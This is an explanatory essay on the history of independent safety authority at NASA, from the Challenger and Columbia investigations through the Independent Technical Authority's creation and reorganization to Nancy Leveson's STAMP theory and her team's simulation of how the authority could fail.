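# Independent safety authority: from the Columbia accident to AI labs

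## Why the Columbia investigators asked for an independent authority (1986 to 2003)

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts aboard. During the launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the shuttle's external fuel tank and knocked a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing from the inside.

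After nearly seven months of investigation, the thirteen-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its *Report Volume I* (2003), which gave NASA's history and organization as much weight among the causes as the foam. The Board asked NASA to create an independent technical authority, a body of engineers outside program management that would set technical requirements and have sole power to grant waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed when a requirement isn't met. NASA already had a safety office that reviewed other people's decisions and advised on them, but the Board wanted a body that would make certain decisions itself. The same distinction now comes up in other fields, including in arguments about where AI companies should put their safety teams.

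### One program held everything

The Space Shuttle Program flew the shuttle for NASA, and its manager was responsible for schedule, cost and results. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Program also controlled safety, technical requirements and waivers of those requirements, and concluded that this arrangement could not work as a check. An engineer who thought a part fell short of its specification had to persuade the same managers who would have to explain a late launch. The Board thought that cost and schedule pressure could distort a judgment about risk without anyone intending it, which is harder to guard against than a deliberate decision. It did not accuse the managers of knowingly risking lives to meet deadlines.

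NASA's Critical Items List tracked 5,396 shuttle hazards. Of these, 4,222 were in the gravest class, meaning failures that would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, and a spacecraft has many such parts, so the high count is less damning than it looks. The bigger problem was that more than 36 percent of the waivers, over 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

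The safety staff were in a poor position to press the matter. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston ran the center's shuttle safety division, served as the Program's own safety manager and represented the headquarters safety office at critical points. The Board counted four roles. Before each launch, this official organized a safety review on behalf of headquarters, which meant independently assessing his own work. NASA's inspector general had complained about overlapping jobs in the same part of the agency in March 2001. The program manager was formally responsible for all shuttle safety but had a safety staff of one person.

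### Seventeen years of similar advice

Most of this was already known in 2003. The shuttle Challenger had broken apart in January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, when hot gas escaped past the rubber seals of a booster rocket. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster contractor had argued for a delay in a teleconference to which nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, the Chief Engineer had a staff of 20 for such matters, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle and another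 spent a tenth.

The commissioners asked for a safety office whose head would report directly to the NASA Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA opened an office that July. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first concluded in *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) that NASA had addressed, or was addressing, the intent of all 39 of the commission's recommendations. But according to the Columbia investigators, the head of the new office never got direct authority, and safety staff at the field centers continued to depend on the programs for money.

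But the Rogers Commission also recommended giving the shuttle's program manager authority over program funding and all shuttle work at the centers, because it saw that money and vital information were bypassing him. Although this was a sensible remedy for the isolation the commission had found at Marshall, combining it with a headquarters safety office that could only advise leads to roughly the arrangement that the Columbia investigators condemned.

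Funding was the main obstacle to independent safety oversight. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) reported that the field centers' safety organizations had budgets of about $124 million that year. More than 90 percent of the money came from the project offices they were supposed to oversee or from the headquarters offices above those projects. Johnson's safety director had already told headquarters in a memorandum that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity." Officials at Johnson told the auditors that the space station project had significantly underfunded safety work and then refused a request for more money.

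NASA's managers declined to centralize safety funding. They argued that a project manager who pays for safety work stays responsible for it, and that he might start leaving safety decisions to a separate office if that office held the budget. They also thought it healthy that safety staff had to defend their requests, and they expected central funding to require many more administrators. Safety managers at the Goddard center said that project funding had caused them no trouble, and the GAO auditors had found no case in which it had made the safety program less effective. The auditors stood by their recommendation because they believed that trade-offs between a project and its oversight should be made at the top of the agency. NASA had still not centralized the funding when Columbia flew its last mission.

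GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996) credited NASA with an open culture in which people could raise safety concerns. But that year NASA was also handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, and it lost inspectors and in-house expertise in the process. NASA later grounded the fleet because of damaged wiring, which inspectors found in every shuttle, and appointed an independent team, as its chairman recalled in *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* (McDonald, 2003). The team worked from October 1999 to March 2000 and made more than 90 findings. The first issue in its report, NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000), is the need for enough staff and resources to keep safety-critical processes from eroding. The team also concluded that the Program treated past success as a reason to accept more risk, and that the safety organization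 lacked independence. In response, NASA formed another team, which recommended better communication, more training and a culture of trust, but the funding did not change.

In 2002, a task force studying whether to contract out more of the shuttle program made a last proposal. Three parties would have to certify each shuttle as ready, each holding a "key": NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety body. Any of them could stop a launch. The Board called the idea imperfect but liked the power to halt a flight. One weakness is that the independent body would give its approval at the end of the process, long after managers had settled what counts as a problem. In any case, the task force briefed its draft report in July 2002, only six months before Columbia launched.

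Reviewers had repeatedly described how programs bought safety services from the centers and decided how much to buy, which meant that the programs paid the people who were checking on them. NASA had responded with a new office and later with advice on communication, but the programs kept paying for their own safety services.

### What the Board asked for

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's central organizational recommendation, R7.5-1, listed eight functions that the new authority should have at a minimum. The table compares them with the arrangements the Board found in 2003.

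| Function of the new authority | Arrangement in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for every shuttle project | The Program held the requirements |
| Grant all waivers to those standards, as the only body able to | The Program granted them |
| Analyze trends and risk from the subsystem up to the whole enterprise | Nobody in Program management had the job of assessing combined risk above the subsystem level |
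| Own the systems for analyzing failure modes and reporting hazards | The Program and its contractors wrote the hazard reports, many of which rested on subjective judgments |
| Analyze hazards across the whole shuttle | The Program had stopped requiring this of Boeing, its contractor, by 2001 |
| Decide what is and is not an anomalous event | A panel under the program manager decided |
| Verify launch readiness independently | The Program ran the review; the headquarters safety office screened it and signed the certificate |
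| Approve the terms for recertifying the aging shuttles | NASA had carried out a ten-year review after Challenger, which the Board thought too loose |

The investigators also asked that Headquarters fund the authority directly, and that the authority have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost. The dispute of 1990 had already made the reason for these conditions clear.

In its next recommendation, R7.5-2, the Board asked that the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters have its own resources and "direct line authority" over the shuttle's entire safety organization, meaning the power to direct those staff as their superior. Until then the office had mostly written policy for them. The Rogers Commission had already made essentially the same request.

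A safety office without its own engineers tends to lose arguments. The Board described safety staff who could either rubber-stamp the Program's analysis or try to win over a committee in which the other side nearly always knew more. Independence and a separate budget would not have helped them much while they still relied on the Program's engineers for the analysis. The Board therefore recommended giving the analysis, and the decisions that depend on it, to an authority with its own engineers. But a body that both writes and waives requirements can also make mistakes, so the Board wanted a separate body to check that the hardware complies. It had seen both kinds of body working side by side in the Navy's submarine program.

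NASA's 1990 objection applies more strongly to this design than to the one it addressed, because managers would lose control of decisions as well as budgets. As far as the Board answered this, it proposed a balance in which program managers would keep control of cost, schedule and the mission, while the authority would control the requirements and have an equal say.

### The foam on STS-112

An independent authority would have had a role after a shuttle flight three months before Columbia's last. On October 7, 2002, during the launch of Atlantis on flight STS-112, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the External Tank. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a foam covering over one of the fittings that join the orbiter to the tank. Columbia's foam would come from the same ramp. The piece from Atlantis's tank hit a ring on one of the boosters and left a gouge about 3 inches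 deep. The shuttle's design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding any dangerous debris.

NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the bipod foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly." That label would have obliged a specific NASA organization to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, declined, even though NASA had applied the label to every earlier bipod foam loss it knew about. Instead, the board assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and report by December 5, but the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped past Columbia's flight as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the schedule for delivering a section of the International Space Station appeared to have influenced the decision.

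On October 31 managers met to review whether STS-113 was ready. The head of the tank project argued that the tank was safe, partly on the incorrect claim that the ramp's design had not changed. The headquarters safety office presented a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off that area again. The investigators later put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten and called the office's calculation a sleight of hand. The head of safety examined the tank project's reasoning closely, and after discussion the participants changed the description of foam loss from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk." Program management accepted the rationale and STS-113 flew. The documents for Columbia's own readiness review contain no discussion of the foam.

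The safety office attended the meeting, raised the matter, and got a phrase changed. Under recommendation R7.5-1, the technical authority would have decided whether the loss was an anomaly. It would also have been responsible for the hazard report on debris and independently verified that the next shuttle was ready.

It is uncertain whether this would have saved Columbia. The Board said only that managers might have reacted differently to the strike on Columbia, or that Columbia might not have flown. NASA had already labeled foam losses from the same ramp as anomalies in 1983, 1990 and 1992, but program offices closed all three cases and the foam kept coming off. In 1983 they closed the case because technicians had repaired the orbiter's damaged tiles, and in 1992 one office closed it by calling the damage an accepted flight risk. An authority that could label a foam loss an anomaly but had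 no say over closing the case would have achieved little. The Board implied in its list that the authority would control both, but did not quite state it.

### Three organizations that did it differently

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board modeled its proposed authority on three organizations with strong safety records. One of them, Naval Reactors, is a joint Navy and Department of Energy organization that manages nuclear propulsion on American warships from research to disposal. The fleet runs the reactors day to day, but an independent division of Naval Reactors sets the operating limits. A technical authority is responsible for both technical requirements and safety, and the Board stressed that the Navy had not simply left safety to an oversight office. The director serves for at least eight years. Staff record the reasoning behind every technical requirement, and leaders press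 for minority opinions. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

The Navy started SUBSAFE, its program for preventing flooding in submarines, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Program managers manage cost and schedule, a technical authority makes the final decisions on requirements, and a separate organization verifies compliance. To depart from a requirement, a program manager needs approval from both the technical authority and the compliance organization, and waivers are few. Recommendations R7.5-1 and R7.5-2 together would have given the shuttle program roughly this structure.

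The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center dating from 1960, checks rocket launches for the Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from the design requirements to a review after the flight, run their own analyses and tests, and give the Air Force a formal letter verifying that the vehicle is ready. According to the Board, they face no schedule or cost pressure. This model fits the authority in R7.5-1 less well than the other two do, because the Board describes the corporation verifying launches but doesn't describe it setting requirements or granting waivers. It is closer to the third key of 2002, yet the Board's conclusion lists it with the Navy programs.

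The comparison is flawed as evidence because the Board chose these organizations for their success. It did not examine any that failed despite having an independent authority, or any that did well without one. The Navy programs also have many other practices, including relentless training and written technical analysis in place of slides, so their record does not show how much of their success came from the separation of powers. The Board also acknowledged differences in size, complexity and mission.

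The Board offered one direct comparison, in which 2.9 percent of expendable rocket launches involving the Aerospace Corporation failed, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum in 2002, and the Board didn't give the number of launches, the period covered or a breakdown by type of rocket. If the Air Force bought more mature rockets than commercial customers did, or spent more on each launch, some of the gap would have appeared without any independent review. Because the comparison doesn't control for such differences, it is weak evidence that review lowered the failure rate.

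The Board had other, better grounds. It consulted researchers from two schools of thought about accidents. High reliability theorists hold that a well-run organization can prevent disasters, while normal accident theorists expect complex systems to fail eventually, whatever their operators do. The Board concluded from both that safety needs a strong culture and lasting commitment, and from normal accident theory in particular that complex organizations need specific mechanisms to maintain that commitment. (Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who later developed her own case for independent safety units, was among the experts at a forum the Board held.) Normal accident theory also provides an argument against adding an independent authority, because extra layers add complexity and complexity produces new failures. The Board acknowledged this risk, warning that reorganizations may create new ways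 to fail, but still recommended one.

The Board based its recommendation mostly on NASA's own record. It considered improving policies and procedures, grounding the shuttle, or changing the structure that controlled the shuttle's technology. It was committed to human spaceflight, so it ruled out grounding. NASA had already added procedures, panels and reviews after Challenger, yet the Board found many of the same faults before both accidents. It also expected the vigilance that follows an accident to fade, as it had before, and wanted an arrangement that would still hold after the fear had passed. This is a fairly good argument by elimination, but the failure of the alternatives at NASA doesn't establish that a technical authority would succeed there.

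The Board considered these changes important but did not require them before the shuttle flew again. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations*, neither R7.5-1 nor R7.5-2 is marked "before return to flight." A related item, R9.1-1, does have that mark. It asked for a detailed plan for the authority, the safety program and a reorganized integration office, with annual progress reports to Congress. The Board thought the reorganization would take longer than shuttle flights could reasonably be delayed, and it expected people inside NASA to resist.

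## How NASA built the authority and then changed it (2003 to 2026)

NASA's first new safety body after Columbia was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), a group of engineers based at the Langley Research Center in Virginia who examine technical concerns that people bring to them. The Board had recommended a different body. NASA's administrator conceived the NESC before the Board finished its report, and it opened on November 1, 2003. Six months later, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects*, it had about 60 full-time staff, up to 200 part-time helpers and a budget of $45 million, and had handled 49 requests. About a quarter of the requests came from the agency itself, and the rest came from individual engineers, safety experts, senior managers and at least two anonymous tipsters.

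No program paid for the NESC, so it had the financial independence that earlier safety offices had lacked. Its director, Ralph Roe, told reporters it could stop a flight. It did delay a flight of the X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft, until the team had properly addressed one member's doubts about the aerodynamics. But the NESC didn't own the shuttle's requirements or grant waivers, which were the main powers in recommendation R7.5-1, and a program could go for months without consulting it.

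NASA took longer to set up that authority. In January 2004 the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), an outside panel NASA had appointed to check its progress, reported that the authority was still being planned and was "a long time away from evaluation."

### How the ITA worked

NASA began operating its Independent Technical Authority (ITA) in January 2005. The ITA had no department of its own. The first of its five governing principles, which appear in the Return to Flight Task Group's *Plenary and Public Meeting* (2005), was that authority must rest with an individual rather than an organization. The administrator delegated the authority to NASA's Chief Engineer, who passed it on to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. Some warrants covered a system, such as the orbiter or the shuttle's propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Holders owned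 the technical standards within the limits of their warrants and could change or waive them.

Warrant holders could not report to a program manager. They charged their hours to a central pool instead of a program's budget, as did their trusted agents. The agents were project engineers who also collected and analyzed data and sat on review panels for a warrant holder. They let a warrant holder follow far more work than one person could, but the information came through people who also worked for the project.

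Under the ITA, a shuttle project that could not meet a technical requirement requested a waiver from the warrant holder for the system. The warrant holder could consult discipline experts and trusted agents, compare the alternatives and their risks, and then approve or refuse the request. The program manager could still spend more money, delay the launch or change the mission, but could not waive the requirement. A manager who disagreed with the warrant holder about safety could take the dispute to headquarters.

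In setting up the ITA, NASA departed from the Board's design by leaving the analysis of hazards across the whole shuttle with an integration office inside the Program. The warrant holder could accept or reject the results, and so had more power than the adviser the Board had criticized, but still started from the Program's analysis.

Many people at NASA disliked the arrangement. The Return to Flight Task Group found much resistance among safety staff, some of whom saw the transfer of standards and waivers to the engineers as a loss of their own authority. The field centers objected to control from headquarters and argued that they could manage technical authority better themselves.

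### Two reviews in August 2005

Discovery flew the first mission after the accident, STS-114, in July 2005. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) published its final report on August 17 and concluded that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations the Board had wanted completed before flights resumed. The 12 included the recommendation on organization, which had required only a plan. The panel called the system of warrants fully consistent with the Board's intent, but reported that some warrant holders would not be in place before the flight and that NASA hadn't settled how the ITA would divide its work with the safety and integration offices. In its *Executive Summary* (2005), the panel called its assessment of the actual changes "mixed" and doubted whether the ITA could yet withstand its internal opponents.

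The safety office changed less. Before the accident, shuttle managers approved about 99 percent of spending on shuttle safety staff and contractors. Under the new plan they would approve about 70 percent, mostly for the contractors' own safety work, and the field centers would control most of the rest. The Board had recommended in R7.5-2 that the headquarters safety office have direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. NASA refused because it wanted field center directors to keep some responsibility for safety. The Task Group sympathized but noted that the decision was contrary to the Board's intent.

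The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Risks Associated with NASA's Plan for Technical Authority* (2005) came out two days after the Task Group's report. As summarized in the office's *Semiannual Report* (2005), the auditors saw a risk in the uncertainty about how NASA would combine engineering and safety standards. They made no recommendation about the ITA because NASA was already revising it. They also found that NASA had departed from the Board's explicit intent for the safety office, and they asked the office's chief to demonstrate that oversight at the centers was healthy, sustainable and independent. NASA's management agreed.

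Seven of the Task Group's 26 members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) were much more critical. In about 20 pages of observations added to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, they thought NASA had put itself under needless schedule pressure as it prepared for the flight. NASA postponed the launch 14 times after the accident, and the target was never more than about a year away, so engineers kept choosing solutions they could finish quickly. One team fitted a simple "drip lip" to part of the fuel tank where ice could form, despite evidence that the part might need a heater. NASA eventually had to roll the shuttle back from the launch pad to install one.

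Their observations about waivers are the most relevant to the ITA. Critics had often told the Program that it had too many waivers, and it had become reluctant to request more. In February 2005 the external tank project proposed to list the gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document," arguing that it would then need no waivers. At a review the same month, a senior program manager said that items didn't have to be certified to fly and that waivers were available if needed. Nobody at the table objected, though more senior people were present. Elsewhere, teams built hardware before anyone had written its requirements. Exclusive power over waivers is of limited use if a project can avoid asking for one, or if there is no written requirement to waive.

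Crippen and colleagues also reported that NASA ignored a formal request from Roe, the NESC's director, for a pause so that his engineers could evaluate new computer models of debris. The NESC and others carried out limited reviews later. Engineers were now encouraged to speak up, but the seven members wrote that "not many more were listening."

Richard Covey, who co-chaired the Task Group, disagreed. He told Kestenbaum in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures* (NPR, August 2005) that the observations did not represent the group and that many members experienced in running large organizations had not signed them. The seven members were also describing two and a half years of work, and the ITA had existed for only the last few months. Their evidence is more useful for understanding the habits the ITA had to overcome than for judging how well it would have worked once established. Still, the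 tank project tried to avoid waivers after the ITA had started.

STS-114 lost several unexpectedly large pieces of foam at a point in the ascent when they posed little risk to the orbiter, but NASA grounded the fleet again until July 2006. The Task Group had warned before the launch that the tank would always shed some debris, so the foam loss was not simply a failure of the new authority. The fleet was still grounded when NASA began to replace the ITA.

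### Authority moves to the field centers

Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005 and reorganized the agency around two chains of command, one for the programs and another, which NASA called institutional, for the field centers and their engineers. According to the last edition of NASA's return-to-flight plan (NASA, 2007), a policy approved in August 2005 made the center directors responsible for engineering. The Chief Engineer had to redesign the technical authority to match, with a transition planned for March 2006.

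The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005), published that November, warned that an authority relying on center directors for its independence might not be what the Board had envisioned. According to the report, it would work only if those directors kept strictly to their institutional duties and avoided the informal chains of command that had contributed to the loss of Columbia. Center directors could also have responsibilities for programs, and a director whose center was building part of a spacecraft would have reasons to want it to fly on time.

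The new system eliminated technical warrant holders and gave their authority to the engineering organizations at each center and to a chief engineer named for each project. NASA also appointed agency-wide experts, called Technical Fellows, who would give advice and improve standards but would not exercise technical authority. Some of the power to enforce requirements now belonged to the engineers doing the projects' technical work. These engineers would know the hardware better than a distant official, which mattered because the safety staff of 2003 had lost arguments for lack of expertise. But they would also sometimes have to judge their own or their colleagues' work.

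Griffin set out the division of powers in an email to NASA executives in April 2006. Engineers outside the program manager's chain of command would set the technical requirements for safe operation. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that those requirements were adequate, the program manager would certify that the program had met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager was right. In a second email in May, Griffin limited the engineers' authority. He wrote that some of them wrongly believed they controlled every requirement, including those for a mission's performance. They could argue about such matters, but program managers and their superiors would decide unless the administrator's office overruled them, which Griffin said would be "a big deal."

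According to the NASA training presentation *Technical Authority Process*, the agency later had three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Each delegates its power to named individuals at lower levels. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe the system as an implementation of R7.5-1.

NASA's program management rules also let individuals formally dissent. Someone who cannot accept a decision can ask the next level of management to review it. If time allows, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upward, as far as the administrator. The program chain and the institutional chain meet only in the administrator's office, so a dispute that neither side will drop is decided by the person who also answers to the White House and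 Congress for NASA's schedule and budget. The Board's design would not have avoided this, because the authority it proposed would still have belonged to an agency with a single head.

### What survived of R7.5-1

NASA kept part of the most important protection. O'Connor, then NASA's chief of safety, explained in *Some Safety Lessons Learned* that a program still needs approval from outside its own chain of command to depart from a technical requirement. He added that a human spacecraft meeting every standard would probably be too heavy to fly, so NASA would always grant some waivers. NASA also kept independent certification before a flight but divided it between the technical authorities and the safety office. The Board's request that the authority approve the recertification of aging shuttles lapsed because NASA decided to retire them.

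NASA replaced the single authority with three, which work largely through the field centers. The change lets the safety office's staff at the centers make decisions of their own instead of only commenting on other people's. They now set requirements for system safety, reliability and risk management, and grant waivers to those requirements. But the same organization now both writes some rules and checks compliance, two jobs that the Board had wanted to separate.

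O'Connor believed the result was what the Board had intended. But he also recalled that Board members, the Task Group and NASA's leaders had been unable to agree on what the Board had intended, and he blamed the disagreement for several false starts and lasting misunderstandings. In his view, the Board had supplied volumes of evidence about the foam but only a short summary about the organization, which left NASA to work out much of the remedy itself. His complaint about the evidence is fair, though he was not a neutral judge. He had once directed the shuttle program and had then run the safety office that NASA had declined to strengthen as R7.5-2 recommended.

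Changes at headquarters did not always reach the staff. *Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change* quotes Sharon Thomas, a technical assistant in the space station program, who told managers at a 2005 conference that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level." She thought this might be because staff had not had a chance to take part.

In July 2025, current and former NASA employees published the Voyager Declaration, an open letter to the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, at a time of staff departures and proposed budget cuts. They objected to any change in technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission assurance, and they warned that a growing culture of silence was undoing the lessons of Columbia. The letter is evidence that these employees valued the system of technical authority and feared for it, but it doesn't show how often the technical authorities had overruled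 a program or whether they had been right to.

### The years without another loss

NASA has not lost a crew since Columbia. In *The Next Accident*, Chaikin describes the NESC's deputy director telling a room of engineers that every day the agency breaks its own record for the longest stretch without a major accident. That record is weak evidence that the technical authority works.

The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011. It had lost two of its first 113 flights. If each remaining flight had carried the same average risk, the chance of completing all 22 without a loss would have been about two in three. No astronauts launched from American soil again until 2020, so the record includes nearly nine years in which NASA had no crewed launches of its own. NASA had also made more than 116 changes to the shuttle's hardware by its second flight after the accident, including removing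 the foam ramp that had destroyed Columbia. Even with a much longer run of safe flights, no one could separate the effect of the authority from that of those repairs.

Counting deaths also leaves out close calls. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. NASA brought the capsule home empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Because no one died, the flight did not interrupt the record that the NESC's deputy director described.

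## Leveson's case for independent safety units (2004 to 2026)

NASA's accident record is not enough to show whether an independent technical authority (ITA) works, so the case for one also depends on a theory of how organizations control risk. Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed such a theory. She believes safety engineers should be independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule but work closely with the engineers who design the system. In 2005 her team simulated NASA's ITA to find out how it might fail.

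### Safety as a problem of control

Accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of failures, each causing the next. Leveson thinks this approach misses accidents in which nothing breaks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As the lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but their designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

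Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. An analyst begins with safety constraints, such as a rule that the lander's engines must stay on until it reaches the surface, and then works out who or what enforces each one. These people, organizations and devices make up the safety control structure. Those at each level constrain the level below, and they need both feedback from it and an accurate picture of what they control. A manager with an outdated picture can make a reasonable decision that turns out to be dangerous.

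Control in this sense includes procedures and shared values as well as orders, and it can weaken without anyone intending it. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed a water-testing laboratory. The private companies that replaced it did not have to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials no longer received the information they needed to oversee the water supply.

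STAMP directs attention to which decisions a safety unit controls and what information reaches it, but it does not imply that the unit must be independent. Leveson's case for independence relies on a further claim about how organizations behave under pressure. Dulac and colleagues argue that getting everyone to agree on the importance of safety is almost never possible, because most organizations exist to do something else. They are replying to high reliability theorists, one of the two schools that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted, who hold that leaders in the safest organizations achieve this agreement. Before the accident, NASA's managers professed a commitment to safety while their staff had screensavers counting down to a space station deadline. If safety will lose some conflicts whatever people profess, an organization needs safeguards that don't depend on agreement.

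### Close to the engineers, separate from the managers

*What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) sets out three principles for placing a safety unit. The unit needs a direct link to decision-makers and influence over what they decide, "independence from project management (but not engineering)," and direct communication with most parts of the organization.

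NASA's safety engineers had little influence, partly because the agency sold their services to projects. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld call this arrangement a "weak matrix" and warn that it can look reassuring on an organization chart long after the safety staff have lost their influence. Colleagues often ignored these engineers and sometimes ostracized them, and at times a single system safety engineer supported a whole center. Two decades later, in *Designing an Effective SMS* (2025), a tutorial on safety management systems, Leveson still advised organizations to give safety work to their best employees instead of those they could most easily spare.

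A safety unit can lose its independence gradually, as the shuttle's Senior Safety Review Panel did. NASA set up the panel in 1981 to review new hazards and the reasons for considering a hazard closed. Its chair and members came from the safety organizations. The Shuttle Program then asked to send advisers. After a few years the Program's representatives were serving as members, and eventually they began to lead the panel. By 2000 the Program was responsible for the panel, supplied its chair in violation of an agency-wide rule, and had more representatives on it than the safety engineers did. A proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes failed after an uproar. By then the panel could review only problems outside NASA's past experience, so it could not review the foam.

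For the third principle, communication, Leveson recommends working groups that cut across the hierarchy. The Navy used one for Aegis, a large combat system for ships. The Navy's principal for safety chaired it, and the members included the main contractor's safety lead and representatives of several Navy offices. They coordinated safety work in their own organizations and supplied information to a separate board that reviewed weapons. Such a group lets the reviewers learn about a design from the people working on it without joining the project.

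Leveson qualifies her call for independence with the words "but not engineering." She has described quality assurance, where NASA had put its safety engineers, as the worst place for them. One reason is that assurance groups often have low status among engineers. Another is that people expect these groups to inspect work after others have done it, when the important design choices are already difficult to reverse.

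*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) uses a medical example to show why an inspector who arrives late can do less to prevent accidents. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, so that a patient receives medication or nutrition by the wrong route. A designer can eliminate the hazard by giving the tubes connectors that don't fit each other. Once a hospital has bought universal connectors, which are cheaper, a safety officer can write policies telling staff to be careful, but these probably won't prevent every mistake.

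In the early American ballistic missile programs, the designers shared responsibility for safety, but no one was specifically assigned to it. Many incidents followed, particularly at the interfaces between subsystems, and Leveson concludes that someone has to lead the work. Her 2025 tutorial recommends having both safety engineers within system engineering and independent oversight. It also suggests adopting SUBSAFE's separation of technical decisions from program management. It warns about organizations where an independent group produces most of the safety paperwork but has little contact with designers and little effect on the product.

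The evidence for these principles is mostly retrospective. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld relied on accident reports, their own experience of NASA, and communications with its current and former safety engineers. This is good evidence about what was wrong at NASA, but they did not look for organizations that kept safety in quality assurance and avoided accidents. Leveson also cites research comparing safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. Senior managers' concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by the quality of their safety information. A well-placed unit might help with both, but the comparison doesn't test placement directly.

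### Simulating the ITA

Leveson's team could apply the theory before the results were known. Between September 2004 and February 2005, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues built models of how pressure and complacency had eroded safety in the shuttle program (*Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, 2005). NASA then asked the team to help plan an assessment of the ITA by finding ways to measure whether it was working.

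In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) began with the hazard that the ITA was supposed to control, which was poor decisions by engineers and managers that lead to an accident. The team reasoned that to prevent this, NASA had to put safety first in technical decisions, leave those decisions to well-qualified experts, supply credible safety analyses throughout a system's life, and give people a way to raise concerns and get them resolved. They traced each requirement to the parts of NASA responsible for it and found some omissions and overlapping duties that could cause conflict.

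They then identified four general ways in which the authority could fail:

- It makes or approves unsafe decisions.
- It forbids safe ones, which undermines NASA's goals and the authority's long-term support.
- It takes too long to decide, which reduces both its impact and its support.
- It makes good decisions that have too little effect on how NASA designs, builds and operates its spacecraft.

The second and third items are easy to overlook after an accident, when people mostly worry that an authority will be too permissive. An authority that is too cautious or slow can lose the support it needs to do its job.

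The team applied these four categories to each part of NASA involved in safety decisions and listed 250 specific risks. Most looked important, but NASA could not feasibly monitor them all, so the team sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and matters that NASA's standard processes could handle. About three-quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in a computer model, which helped the team decide which ones to measure.

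The model used system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities such as workload, staffing and risk affect one another over time. It had nine connected parts, including the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the resources for safety, and the ITA itself. In an earlier version, the team had represented the ITA by assuming better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, and risk unsurprisingly fell. In the new version, the ITA's effectiveness and credibility could rise or fall with conditions.

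The team ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the ITA by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the ITA quickly became effective and kept risk low for a long time. Even then, its effectiveness slowly declined, because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. In the other runs, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed, and serious incidents and accidents became frequent.

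Workload explains much of the collapse. When the number of safety problems under investigation increases, the technical warrant holders and their trusted agents at first work faster, and the backlog shrinks. But the trusted agents also have project work, so as the load keeps growing they begin to cut corners. Poorer investigations lead to less effective corrections, and unresolved problems accumulate. Eventually the staff cannot deal with each case in time, and a process that used to correct itself makes the backlog worse.

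Declining credibility makes recovery harder. The best engineers want prestigious assignments, so they avoid an authority that seems to be losing influence. By the time accidents persuade managers to spend more on safety, the warrant holders no longer have enough standing to use the money well. Overwhelmed by problems, they and the safety staff issue many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

In the model, the accumulation of waivers, which an overseer might naturally count, became noticeable only when risk was already rising rapidly. A low count can also mislead, because engineers may be avoiding waiver requests, as the external tank project had tried to do. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning, but it could mislead too if warrant holders were not hearing about problems. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising signs was whether the authority could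 keep recruiting the best engineers, which NASA could track through staff quality, turnover and job applications.

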